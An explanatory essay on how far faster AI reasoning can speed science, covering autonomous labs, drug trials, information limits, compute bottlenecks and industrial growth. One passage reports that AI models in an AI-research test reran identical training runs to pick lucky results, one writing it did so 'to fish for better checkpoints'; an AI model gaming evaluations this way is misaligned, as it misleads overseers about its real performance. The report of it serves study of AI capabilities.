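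This happened at a robotic laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that reactions meant to incubate for 20 hours sometimes stayed in the incubator for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. Other batches incubated for only 6 hours because a different incubator, which could shake them, was free. So even the 20 hours in the table depends partly on equipment.

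Safety rules also add time. In the United States, a company that wants to try a new drug on people must apply to the Food and Drug Administration and then wait 30 days in case the agency objects. Governments could shorten such waits, at some risk of missing a hazard. But biology sets some of the time that safety rules require, since a three-month trial can't detect a side effect that takes six months to appear.

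### A project of ten rounds

Suppose a project needs ten rounds of experiments, each depending on the result of the one before. Each round takes two days of thinking and five days of waiting.

| | Thinking per round | Waiting per round | Whole project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 2 days | 5 days | 70 days | |
| Thinking 1,000 times faster | 3 minutes | 5 days | 50 days | 1.4 |
| Waiting halved | 2 days | 2.5 days | 45 days | 1.6 |
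| Both | 3 minutes | 2.5 days | 25 days | 2.8 |

As Amdahl's law predicts, halving the wait saves more time here than making thought a thousand times faster. After the first thousandfold speedup, only 29 minutes of thinking remain, so a second could save no more than that, while halving the wait would nearly halve the whole project. A fast thinker might also need fewer rounds, which the table leaves out.

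### When does it help to run experiments in parallel?

A laboratory can run experiments at the same time if it can plan all of them at the start. Smith and colleagues tested 29,527 recipes for making a protein. The incubations alone would have taken 67 years if run one after another at 20 hours each. They divided the recipes into six rounds instead, and six 20-hour incubations add up to five days.

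The later recipes were better because the AI designed them using results from the earlier ones. Testing every recipe in a single round would have prevented this improvement.

A laboratory can sometimes save time by running experiments in parallel instead of in sequence, but it has to run more of them. If an experiment has two possible results that call for different follow-ups, the laboratory can run both follow-ups alongside it and ignore the one it doesn't need. That completes two rounds in the time of one, using three experiments instead of two. Running ten rounds at once would require 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023, experiments, and more than a billion if each experiment had ten possible results.

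This trick fails when an experiment needs something that an earlier one produces. Since 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski and his colleagues have kept twelve populations of *E. coli* evolving for more than 75,000 generations. Using twelve populations makes it more likely that an interesting change will evolve in at least one of them, but it doesn't bring any population to its 75,000th generation sooner.

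The pace of Lenski's experiment also depends on how often the researchers transfer the bacteria. Each day they move 1% of each population into fresh food. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations (log₂ 100), then run out of food and stop growing until the next day. More frequent transfers would fit more generations into a year but would change the conditions in which the bacteria evolve.

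Waiting for a result is worthwhile only if the experimenter uses it. Hur and Lee cite a 2025 study in which Gupta and colleagues shuffled the experimental results they gave to AI agents. The agents often chose the same next experiments anyway, so they might as well have run all the experiments at once.

### Laboratories where AI chooses the experiments

In Smith and colleagues' study, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed the experiments and Ginkgo's robots carried them out. The aim was to make a fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible by cell-free synthesis, which uses machinery extracted from cells instead of living cells. Each round went as follows:

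1. GPT-5 designed plates of 78 recipes each. Every recipe appeared four times on its plate, alongside controls.
2. A program rejected designs that the robots could not carry out.
3. The robots mixed the ingredients, incubated the plates and measured how brightly each sample glowed.
4. GPT-5 analysed the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next round.

The best published recipe cost $698 per gram of protein. After six rounds GPT-5 had one that cost $422, a reduction of 40%.

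The six rounds took six months. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that GPT-5 needed about an hour per cycle to analyse the data and propose new experiments. That time and five days of incubation together account for only a small part of the six months.

Smith and colleagues do not break down the rest, but they describe a lot of work by people. At first, identical samples on the same plate differed by more than 40%, so Ginkgo's staff adjusted the ingredients until the robots could dispense them accurately. Staff also bought new ingredients that GPT-5 had asked for, changed the DNA and improved the cell extract. Some rounds were large too, with up to 146 plates to process. The last three rounds took only two months in total, half as long as the first three. (Scientific American gives two months as the length of the whole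 project.)

The study doesn't show how much time AI saved, because no human team did the same work for comparison. Smith and colleagues believe the speed and scale would have been impossible without AI. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory set the earlier record, called the result "a pretty big deal". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* is more cautious. The largest improvement came when GPT-5 gained access to the internet and to the paper by Jewett's group, but the DNA and cell extract improved at the same time, so the cause is unclear. The recipes were also optimized for a single protein. When the researchers used one of them to make twelve other proteins, only six showed up in a standard test.

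*The convergent laboratory* (2026) reports a bigger saving, from a laboratory that searched for a catalyst to make propylene, a raw material for plastics. The search took 5 weeks, compared with an estimated 60 weeks by conventional methods. That would be a twelvefold speed-up, but nobody carried out the 60-week search. The speed-up was also not due to automation alone, because chemists contributed their own knowledge as the system learned.

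A quick result can mislead, as one did in Google's automated laboratory. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* describes fast cycles in which AI agents designed molecules, tested them with robots and found some that bind tightly to cancer targets. 张 (2026) reports in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* that in one search, the system identified a molecule as an improvement, but control experiments showed that it didn't recognize its target. The system then changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Skipping the controls would have shortened that round but might have wasted several later ones. Google's scientists still review the designs, check the procedures and supervise the robots.

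### The dispute over A-Lab

Checking results can take far longer than running the experiments. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, makes inorganic materials by mixing powders and baking them. In 2023 its team reported running 21 experiments a day for 17 days and making 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted, according to Chemistry World. The chemist Robert Palgrave soon pointed out "very serious problems" with the analysis. He and another chemist, Leslie Schoop, went through the data and concluded that none of the compounds was new.

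More than two years after the original paper, Szymanski, Rendy and their A-Lab colleagues published *Author Correction*, which upheld most of the syntheses but not the claim of 41 discoveries. They explain that "new" had meant new to the laboratory's prediction software, not necessarily to science. They rechecked the X-ray measurements by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes, with the other four inconclusive. They dropped one other compound because it had been in the software's training data by mistake.

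Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. That figure probably describes throughput, since a furnace takes just as long to bake a powder when a robot loads it. The robots also work through the night, but a spill, a jammed rack or a missing ingredient can stop them. A graduate student then gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from home using the laboratory's cameras.

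### How much has AI shortened drug development?

So far, the clearest reports of time saved come from the stages before human trials. The conventional times for the first two stages in this table come from IntuitionLabs (2025), an AI vendor to the drug industry. The other rows are typical US figures.

| Stage | Conventional time |
|---|---|
| Discovery: choosing a target in the body and finding a molecule that acts on it | 3 to 6 years |
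| Preclinical tests in cells and animals | 1 to 2 years |
| Phase I trial, mainly for safety | Several months |
| Phase II trial, for early signs of benefit | Several months to 2 years |
| Phase III trial, to confirm benefit in many patients | 1 to 4 years |
| Review by the FDA | 8 to 12 months |

The best-known example is rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine developed with AI. It went from choosing a target to a phase I trial in under 30 months, while the industry average is close to six years, according to IntuitionLabs. Insilico published phase II results in June 2025, and the researchers concluded that the drug needed larger and longer trials.

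One success doesn't establish a general rate. IntuitionLabs warns against treating the design times companies report as general comparisons with conventional development, and considers the effect on whole programmes unsettled. Companies can also choose easier targets, and they have little reason to publicize slow projects.

Even if every drug matched rentosertib, the total time would fall by much less than half. Suppose that discovery and preclinical testing take six years, and trials and review take another seven. Cutting the six years to two and a half would shorten the total from 13 years to 9.5, a speed-up of 1.4 times. Cutting them to zero would shorten it to seven years, a speed-up of 1.9 times.

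Other AI companies have had a mixed record. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (September 2025) described an industry still waiting for trial results to prove its technology. IntuitionLabs reports that Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google DeepMind's work on predicting protein structures, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 but had not given a drug to a patient by mid-2026. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had moved the target for starting trials from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026. Meanwhile, Generate:Biomedicines was moving an asthma drug into phase III.

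AI could shorten the trials themselves by finding patients sooner. Enrolling them for a mid-stage trial can take up to 18 months, according to Biocompare's *Accelerating Drug Discovery with Generative AI*. Better drugs would help as well. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to

1 / (size of the drug's effect)².

A drug that works twice as well can be tested on about a quarter as many patients, which would cut 18 months of enrolment to four and a half if patients joined at the same rate. But if the treatment lasts a year, the trial still has to run for a year after the last patient joins.

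The Covid-19 vaccines show how fast the whole process can go. Moderna and its partners settled on the design of their vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, so designing it instantly would have saved two days. The FDA authorized it eleven months later, in December. Governments paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccine worked, and researchers began each phase of the trials before the previous one had finished. The virus was spreading so quickly that within a few months enough unvaccinated volunteers had fallen ill for researchers to compare them with the vaccinated ones. The FDA still required two months of follow-up after the last dose for at least half of the volunteers.

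## Can better reasoning replace experiments?

Better reasoning can greatly reduce the number of experiments a project needs, but it can't supply information that nobody has observed. How much time it saves depends on the field. An old measurement may already hold the answer to a question in physics, but the effects of taking a new drug for ten years show up only after somebody has taken it for ten years.

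### Ways to shorten the wait

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even minds a thousand times faster than humans would have to wait for results. But in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another online supplement to their book, they list ways in which extra thought can shorten the wait:

- Work out the answer from existing observations or from a simulation. Some AI models learn to control robots purely in simulation.
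- Find a faster test that is just as reliable, or run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel.
- Combine several tests in one experiment and do the extra work of untangling the results.
- Build better equipment. Instead of asking a laboratory to synthesize many drugs, an AI could ask for one bacterium whose genes make all of them.
- Skip the test, and build a device that works whichever of the leading theories is true.

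Engineers already rely more on reasoning when tests are slow or expensive. Programmers can run new code in seconds, so they test constantly. Space probes are expensive and hard to repair, so their designers plan for years and pack in as many instruments as they can. This reduces the number of launches needed, but it doesn't shorten the journey. The New Horizons probe took nine and a half years to reach Pluto.

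### How much can one observation rule out?

Yudkowsky gives the theoretical limit in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). One bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining hypotheses, weighted by their probability. Picking out one of N equally likely hypotheses therefore takes at least log₂ N bits on average.

Suppose one of 1,024 vials of vaccine contains bacteria. A culture takes five days to show whether a sample is contaminated, and the laboratory has room for ten cultures at a time. Testing each vial separately would take about 52 batches on average, or 260 days.

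A better design needs only one batch. The experimenter numbers the vials from 0 to 1,023 in binary, using ten digits for each. The first culture gets a drop from every vial whose first digit is 1, the second gets a drop from every vial whose second digit is 1, and so on. After five days, the experimenter writes down, in order, 1 for each culture that grew bacteria and 0 for each that did not. The result is the contaminated vial's number in binary.

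The design makes the search 52 times faster, but further thought can't improve it much, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 cases and the bacteria still need five days to grow. Old data could reduce the testing needed. If a temperature log showed that only 16 vials had ever been warm enough for bacteria, four cultures would be enough. If it pointed to a single vial, the laboratory could skip the test, but only because the temperatures had already been recorded.

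Unreliable tests supply less information. A yes-or-no test that is wrong a fraction p of the time gives at most

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

At an error rate of 10%, each culture provides at most 0.53 bits, so finding the vial reliably would take at least 19 cultures instead of ten. At 40%, each provides at most 0.03 bits, and the laboratory would need more than 340 cultures.

### The falling apple

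In Yudkowsky's story, the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. The average IQ on Earth is 140, and people spend decades analysing a few million bits at a time. By the third picture in the message, they have worked out much of the physics of the universe it comes from. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple.

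The limit of one halving per bit does not rule this out. Three uncompressed frames from a basic webcam hold about 22 million bits, far more than it takes to write down Einstein's equations. But many of those bits are redundant, and most have nothing to do with gravity.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal argues that the pictures don't contain the relevant information. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on each with about 0.02 newtons. On video, the apples fall side by side without approaching each other, which looks like evidence that masses don't attract. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish had to build a special balance with 160-kilogram weights and shield it from the air. More video would not help much, since the 21st frame adds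 little to the first 20.

Part of this dispute is about what the claim means. titotal takes it to mean that the AI would have good reason to believe general relativity, but Yudkowsky says only that the theory would be among the hypotheses the AI considered. The weaker claim is more plausible, because one of titotal's rival explanations for the falling apple is that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship, and Einstein developed general relativity from a similar idea, that a person in a closed room could not tell gravity from acceleration.

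Listing a theory as a possibility is not much use to an optimizer that has to act, though. titotal illustrated the post with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer-generated. The programs that generated them contained neither Newton's nor Einstein's law of gravity, so a mind that confidently deduced either law from the pictures would have been wrong.

Even the people in the story don't rely on thought alone. Once they gain access to the aliens' internet, they read papers on physics experiments the aliens have already done and get laboratories to make proteins for them.

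### Relativity, satellites and the genome

Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement also uses general relativity as a historical example. It says that the theory was first tested on new data after eight years, during the solar eclipse of May 1919, but that the wait delayed nothing because the orbit of Mercury had already shown that Einstein was right.

Einstein published the finished theory of general relativity in November 1915, three and a half years before the 1919 eclipse, not eight. In 1911, eight years before the eclipse, he had used an earlier argument to predict that the Sun would bend passing starlight by about 0.87 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The correct figure is about 1.75, so anyone who trusted the 1911 argument would have been wrong by a factor of two.

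Still, Einstein found the mistake without new observations. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated that a draft of the new theory explained only 18 of them. The finished version explained all 43 and also doubled the predicted bending of light. Einstein could therefore use old data to tell a wrong theory from a better one, as Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires. But astronomers had spent two centuries collecting those data, and webcam footage could not have replaced them.

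The supplement suggests that a fast civilization could have tested the theory sooner, for example with clocks on satellites. Such a test takes less than a day once satellites and atomic clocks are available, but human engineers did not put a caesium clock in orbit until 1977.

That clock flew on a test satellite for GPS, which had a correction for relativity that engineers could switch on. They left it off for about 20 days, found that the clock ran fast by 442.5 parts in a trillion, against a prediction of 446.5, and then switched it on. The supplement uses GPS as an example of hedging, though it describes satellites with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't, rather than a correction that could be switched on. The hedge worked because there were only two possibilities and a switch was easy to add. A drug company can't hedge this way against a new medicine turning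 out to be toxic. The hedge was also an experiment, since the engineers measured the clock's rate in orbit before they switched on the correction.

The Human Genome Project is a weaker example. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished $300 million under budget and two years early, which is only 1.15 times as fast as planned. According to the supplement, most of the mapping happened in the last two years, so the pace in those years was at least 5.5 times the average of the first eleven.

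That gain came from better methods and machines for reading DNA. Scientists still had to measure the sequence because they could not deduce it by reasoning. About 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches, stayed unread until 2022, when newer machines could read much longer pieces.

### What does an accurate simulation cost?

A simulation can replace an experiment if programmers know the rules and have enough computing power to apply them. Chess meets both conditions, so Google DeepMind's AlphaZero could become stronger than any human by playing against itself. Physicists also know the rules that govern ordinary molecules, but applying them exactly takes far too much computation. An exact description of 300 interacting qubits takes up to 2³⁰⁰ numbers, far more than any ordinary computer could store. Chemists use approximations instead, and have to check them against experiments.

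Simulations can also be much slower than the real process. A typical protein simulation advances in steps of about two femtoseconds, because longer steps would miss the fastest vibrations. Simulating one millisecond of the protein's motion therefore takes 5 × 10¹¹ steps, computed one after another. If each step takes a microsecond to compute, the simulation takes almost six days. It shows where every atom went, but it runs 500 million times slower than the real protein moves.

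DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how the protein folds. It learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over some 50 years. A prediction now takes minutes and often saves months of laboratory work, but this is possible only because of those earlier experiments.

In chaotic systems, small errors grow exponentially, which makes long forecasts impossible even with a perfect simulation. If an error doubles every d days, a forecast stays useful for about

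d × log₂(largest acceptable error / initial error) days.

If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about ten doublings, or 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20 days. In the real atmosphere the gain is smaller, because errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large storms.

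The same formula can also allow predictions far ahead. The Solar System is chaotic, but an error in the Earth's position grows only about tenfold every ten million years. An error of 15 metres today would take a hundred million years to reach 150 million kilometres, the distance to the Sun. Astronomers can therefore predict eclipses centuries ahead. An optimizer may also be able to steer a system that it can't predict. A pilot flying through turbulence doesn't need to forecast every gust, as long as they correct for each one quickly enough.

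### Why might experience be hard to replace?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a middle position. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He asks what the "marginal returns to intelligence" would be, meaning how much a little more intelligence would help with a given task. Particle physicists, for example, already have many theories and too little data to choose between them. A superintelligence might do no better, except by getting a larger accelerator built sooner. Similarly, he argues that in a chaotic system, such as three bodies moving under one another's gravity, even a very powerful AI could generally predict only slightly further ahead than people can now.

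Yet Amodei thinks extra intelligence would still be useful despite social obstacles and the need for real-world data. He expects AI to bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within a decade. Much of biology depends on a few discoveries, such as new ways to measure or edit cells, and he thinks more talented researchers could make these at least ten times as often. As evidence, he points out that biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

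The history of CRISPR only partly supports the idea that better reasoning can replace experiments. In the 1980s biologists had seen odd repeated DNA sequences and did not know what they were for. In 2005 several groups searched databases and found that the DNA between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. Smarter researchers might well have made that connection sooner, once the databases contained enough viral sequences. But it took an experiment with bacteria, published in 2007, to confirm that the sequences protect against infection, and more experiments to find the parts that a gene-editing tool needs.

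The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the outside world limits how quickly people can develop uses for AI. Makers of self-driving cars, for instance, had to learn from real roads, and they had to start on a small scale and expand gradually because mistakes can kill.

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) applies a similar argument to skill. AI models get good at what they can practise, and for most work they have nothing to practise on. Writing about a task is usually commentary, so training a model on it is like training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games. Code is an exception, because the text is the work itself. There is no comparable record of people negotiating with an armed group or raising money for a company, so even a model that learned a thousand times as much from each example would have no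 examples to learn from.

Reed doubts that simulations can replace experiments. Customers reveal what they want partly by choosing, so an AI trained on simulated customers might only get better at pleasing simulated customers. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In one popular programming test, the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the AI-written repairs that automatic graders accepted.

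This objection is convincing for tasks where other people's reactions determine success. It is weaker in mathematics, where a proof checker gives agents instant and reliable feedback. Practice can also happen in parallel. If a million copies of a model each negotiate one contract and their developer pools the results, the next version can learn from a million negotiations conducted in the time one takes. But that learning still has to wait until somebody can tell which contracts were good, which may take years.

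### When the experiment is a computation

Most experiments in AI research are training runs, which require computing power but no waiting for anything to grow or heat up. Researchers still need to run them because they can rarely predict from theory which ideas will work. Some people expect a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing more chips. Whether this can happen depends partly on how well extra reasoning can make up for a fixed supply of experiments.

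Economists describe trade-offs of this kind with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula. If the two inputs have equal weight, it is

Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here L is the amount of mental labour, K is the computing power available for experiments, and Y is the speed of software progress. All three start at 1. The parameter ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, the two inputs are perfect substitutes and Y is their average.

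If ρ is negative, each input limits how much the other can raise the speed. As L grows, L^ρ approaches zero, so with K fixed at 1 the speed can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ). When ρ is −1, the formula becomes Amdahl's law for a loop that is half thinking and half waiting. The last column of the table shows the result of 900 times as much labour, as in Forethought's thought experiment, with no extra computing power.

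| ρ | Highest possible speed-up | Speed-up from 900 times as much labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 6 | 5 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 10 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 17 |
| 0 | No limit | 30 |

Epoch AI used this model to argue that a shortage of computing power could soon stop a software intelligence explosion. Nobody had a good estimate of ρ for AI research, but a study of American manufacturing implied a value of about −0.4.

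Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, gives several reasons to expect a value closer to zero:

1. The economic studies measure what happens when a firm hires more workers. They don't cover workers who become smarter or think faster.
2. In those studies the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, and the argument stretches the result over many orders of magnitude.
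3. Researchers need experiments, and more efficient software lets them run more experiments on the same chips.
4. Over longer periods, people reorganize their work to make better use of whatever is plentiful. Fast AI researchers might do this within days or weeks.

A sceptic could object to the third point that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter. Davidson replies that progress did not slow down over the previous decade, even though the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips and so reduced the number of such experiments the world could run.

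Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, limited computing power would make little difference at first and a large difference later. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He says he wrote the post quickly and could easily change his mind.

One reader raised a more basic problem with the model. If a world had today's chips but only one AI researcher, who thought ten times more slowly than usual, the formula with ρ = −0.4 would imply that adding researchers could never make progress more than about six times as fast, which is absurd. The ceiling depends on which input is scarcer at the start, and giving the inputs equal weight assumes, without evidence, that today's companies have them in balance.

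### Is AI research already speeding up?

AI models are still poor at finding new training methods by themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report a test in which Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of chip time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Each model had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training, and it seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol already knew.

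Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from lucky results. The best of ten identical runs scores, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the true average, so picking the best run can make a useless method look good. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

Newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training still fell short of its results, as did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the text, so a shortage of ideas was not the only problem. The test covers only one invention, but *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, describes similar trouble in two other projects. In both, agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected the results.

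Evidence from inside AI companies is mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found that AI was automating some parts of AI research, but found no significant acceleration of the research as a whole. On November 29 the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that AI systems helping to improve their successors had been a major factor in the company's recent progress. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) notes that Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs without people. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next models.

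The two statements can both be true. AI could do a lot of the work on a new model while the overall pace stays the same, for example if progress is getting harder or if training runs still set the schedule. A company can also release models more often without improving them any faster.

Progress does seem to have sped up at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about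 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the earlier rate with AI as a plausible cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year.

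But companies use compute for more than training. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had good reason to give its faster researchers more compute for experiments too, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. In his formula, doubling both labour and experimental compute doubles the rate of progress, with labour contributing a factor of 1.46 and compute 1.37. On a logarithmic scale, labour's share is 55%, which would reduce METR's 80% to 44%.

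A twofold speed-up is weak evidence of how well reasoning can replace experiments in AI research, because it could happen at any ρ above −1 even with no extra computing power. A speed-up of more than sixfold on a fixed supply of chips would be much better evidence, since it would rule out the value of ρ from manufacturing, but neither company has reported one.

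## How fast could an AI system act on the physical world?

How fast an AI system can act on the world depends mainly on which channel it uses. A system connected to the internet can place a trade within milliseconds, while a new factory usually takes a year or two to build.

| Channel | Typical delay | What sets the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and trades | Milliseconds | Distance, and the computers that relay the message |
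| Machines already online | Milliseconds to minutes | Inertia, and the strength of motors and brakes |
| People carrying out requests | Minutes to months | Attention, skill, travel and permission |
| New factories | 1 to 2 years | Construction and the delivery of equipment |
| Equipment that builds more equipment | Perhaps a year per doubling at first | Energy, materials and whichever part is slowest to make |

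Japan's railways use earthquake detectors to brake trains before the shaking reaches them. The damaging waves travel at about 3.5 kilometres per second, so they take about 29 seconds to reach a train 100 kilometres away. If detection and warning take 4 seconds, 25 remain for braking. A train at 300 km/h that slows by one metre per second every second needs 83 seconds to stop, but in 25 seconds it slows to 210 km/h, which removes half its kinetic energy. Better brakes could slow the train much more than a faster computer could, since faster computing would add at most a few seconds of braking.

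People are slower than machines because they have to read a request, decide whether to comply, and then do the work.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, a simple trading program helped cause one of the fastest falls in US stock market history. An investment fund was using the program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a US futures commissioner, puts their value at over $4 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly that used up the order.

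This rule created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and resold them to one another. That raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold more. If each contract it sold changed hands about 11 times in the next minute, 9% of that volume would equal the original sale. If the contracts changed hands more often than that, the program's sales would grow every minute even if nobody else joined in.

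FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. Prices fell by more than 5% within minutes, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the two US market regulators. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software automatically stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause let traders enter and change orders, which led to the recovery. Prices rose even though the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, so its sales alone can't explain the crash, which also depended on how many buyers were willing to trade.

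The pause did not cover individual shares. Some traded for as little as a penny and others for as much as $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. The regulators took nearly five months to publish their full explanation.

### Faster than people can respond

The Flash Crash was far slower than physical limits allow, but it was fast compared with the people who might have stopped it, and that comparison often matters more. Sandberg calls a difference in speed between a process and its controller a "cybernetic gap". Slow control can be worse than none. For example, someone who steers a boat by where it was ten seconds ago will turn too late, overshoot and then overcorrect.

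A shorter distance can reduce the time available for a decision even if nothing moves faster. A nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Moscow to Washington, which leaves just enough time for a telephone call between governments. A missile fired from Islamabad would reach Delhi in about 5 minutes.

Bostrom classifies possible transitions to superintelligence by how their length compares with the time people need to make decisions. In a slow transition, governments can deliberate and pass laws. In a moderate one, they mainly have time for measures they have planned in advance. In a fast one, lasting perhaps hours or days, human decisions hardly matter, even though a few days is an extremely long time for a computer.

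One remedy is to automate the safeguard too, as the exchange did with its five-second pause. But Sandberg warns that such circuit breakers stop only the events their designers described in advance, and may create a false sense of security. Competition is also a problem, because when human approval is the slowest step, whoever drops it gains an advantage. High-frequency traders cut their delays from about a second around 2000 to a few milliseconds by 2010, and human traders can no longer compete with them on speed.

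### When fast decisions gain nothing

In October 2013 the Israeli military posted on Twitter about the Yom Kippur War, fought 40 years earlier. Oil prices jumped because the post looked like news of a new attack, and traders who stopped to check risked acting too late. Deciding faster would not have improved their decisions. Sandberg argues that once computation is fast enough, the limit on decision speed is how much uncertainty the decision-maker can accept.

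Suppose an online shop wants to know whether a lower price would raise the share of visitors who buy something from 10% to 11%. A standard statistical test needs about 15,000 visitors for each price. If the shop has 1,000 visitors a day, collecting the data takes 30 days. Analysing the results in a microsecond instead of an hour would shorten the test by only about an hour.

Rare events cause the same difficulty. If a program fails about once a month, its developers need months to find out whether a fix has worked. They can shorten this wait by giving the program to more users, but not by thinking faster about the failures they have already seen.

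### Growth by doubling

Messages and existing machines are enough for many purposes, but a system that needs a thousand times as many machines has to build them. The quickest way is to build equipment that builds more equipment. If the total doubles in a time T, then after a time t it has grown by a factor of

2^(t/T).

By the estimates in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, world output doubled about every 900 years for most of the past seven millennia, and about every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) examines whether AI and robots could make it double much faster. The note describes three stages:

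1. **AI-directed human labour.** AI systems watch workers through phones and cameras and tell them what to do. Forethought estimates that this could double the output of each worker, triple it again through better-run firms, and double it once more as office workers move to manual jobs. Together these gains come to about tenfold.
2. **Fully autonomous robot factories.** Robots do all the physical work, including making more robots. No single robot has to copy itself, as long as the factories can together replace everything in them.
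3. **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines build things much faster than large ones can.

*The industrial explosion*, a version of the note posted on a forum, suggests that the first tenfold gain could take only a few years. This seems optimistic, because the best firms may owe part of their lead to better machines or products, which instructions to workers would not reproduce.

### How quickly could robots double?

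Forethought estimates the initial doubling time in two ways, assuming present physical technology and plentiful AI labour. The first compares factories' annual output with the value of their buildings and equipment. In 2022, US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that output could become new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Forethought thinks better management by AI could make this two to four times faster.

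The second estimate is of how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, at twice the average human pace, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But robot makers would soon need new factories, and building those quickly is expensive, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Free planning and design by AI might lower it to about one year.

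Both estimates depend on present prices, which would change if every factory tried to expand at once. The note also gives inconsistent figures, "on the order of a year" in one place and "a few years" in another. The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, but solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years when demand was high, so a doubling time of one or two years is not far from precedent.

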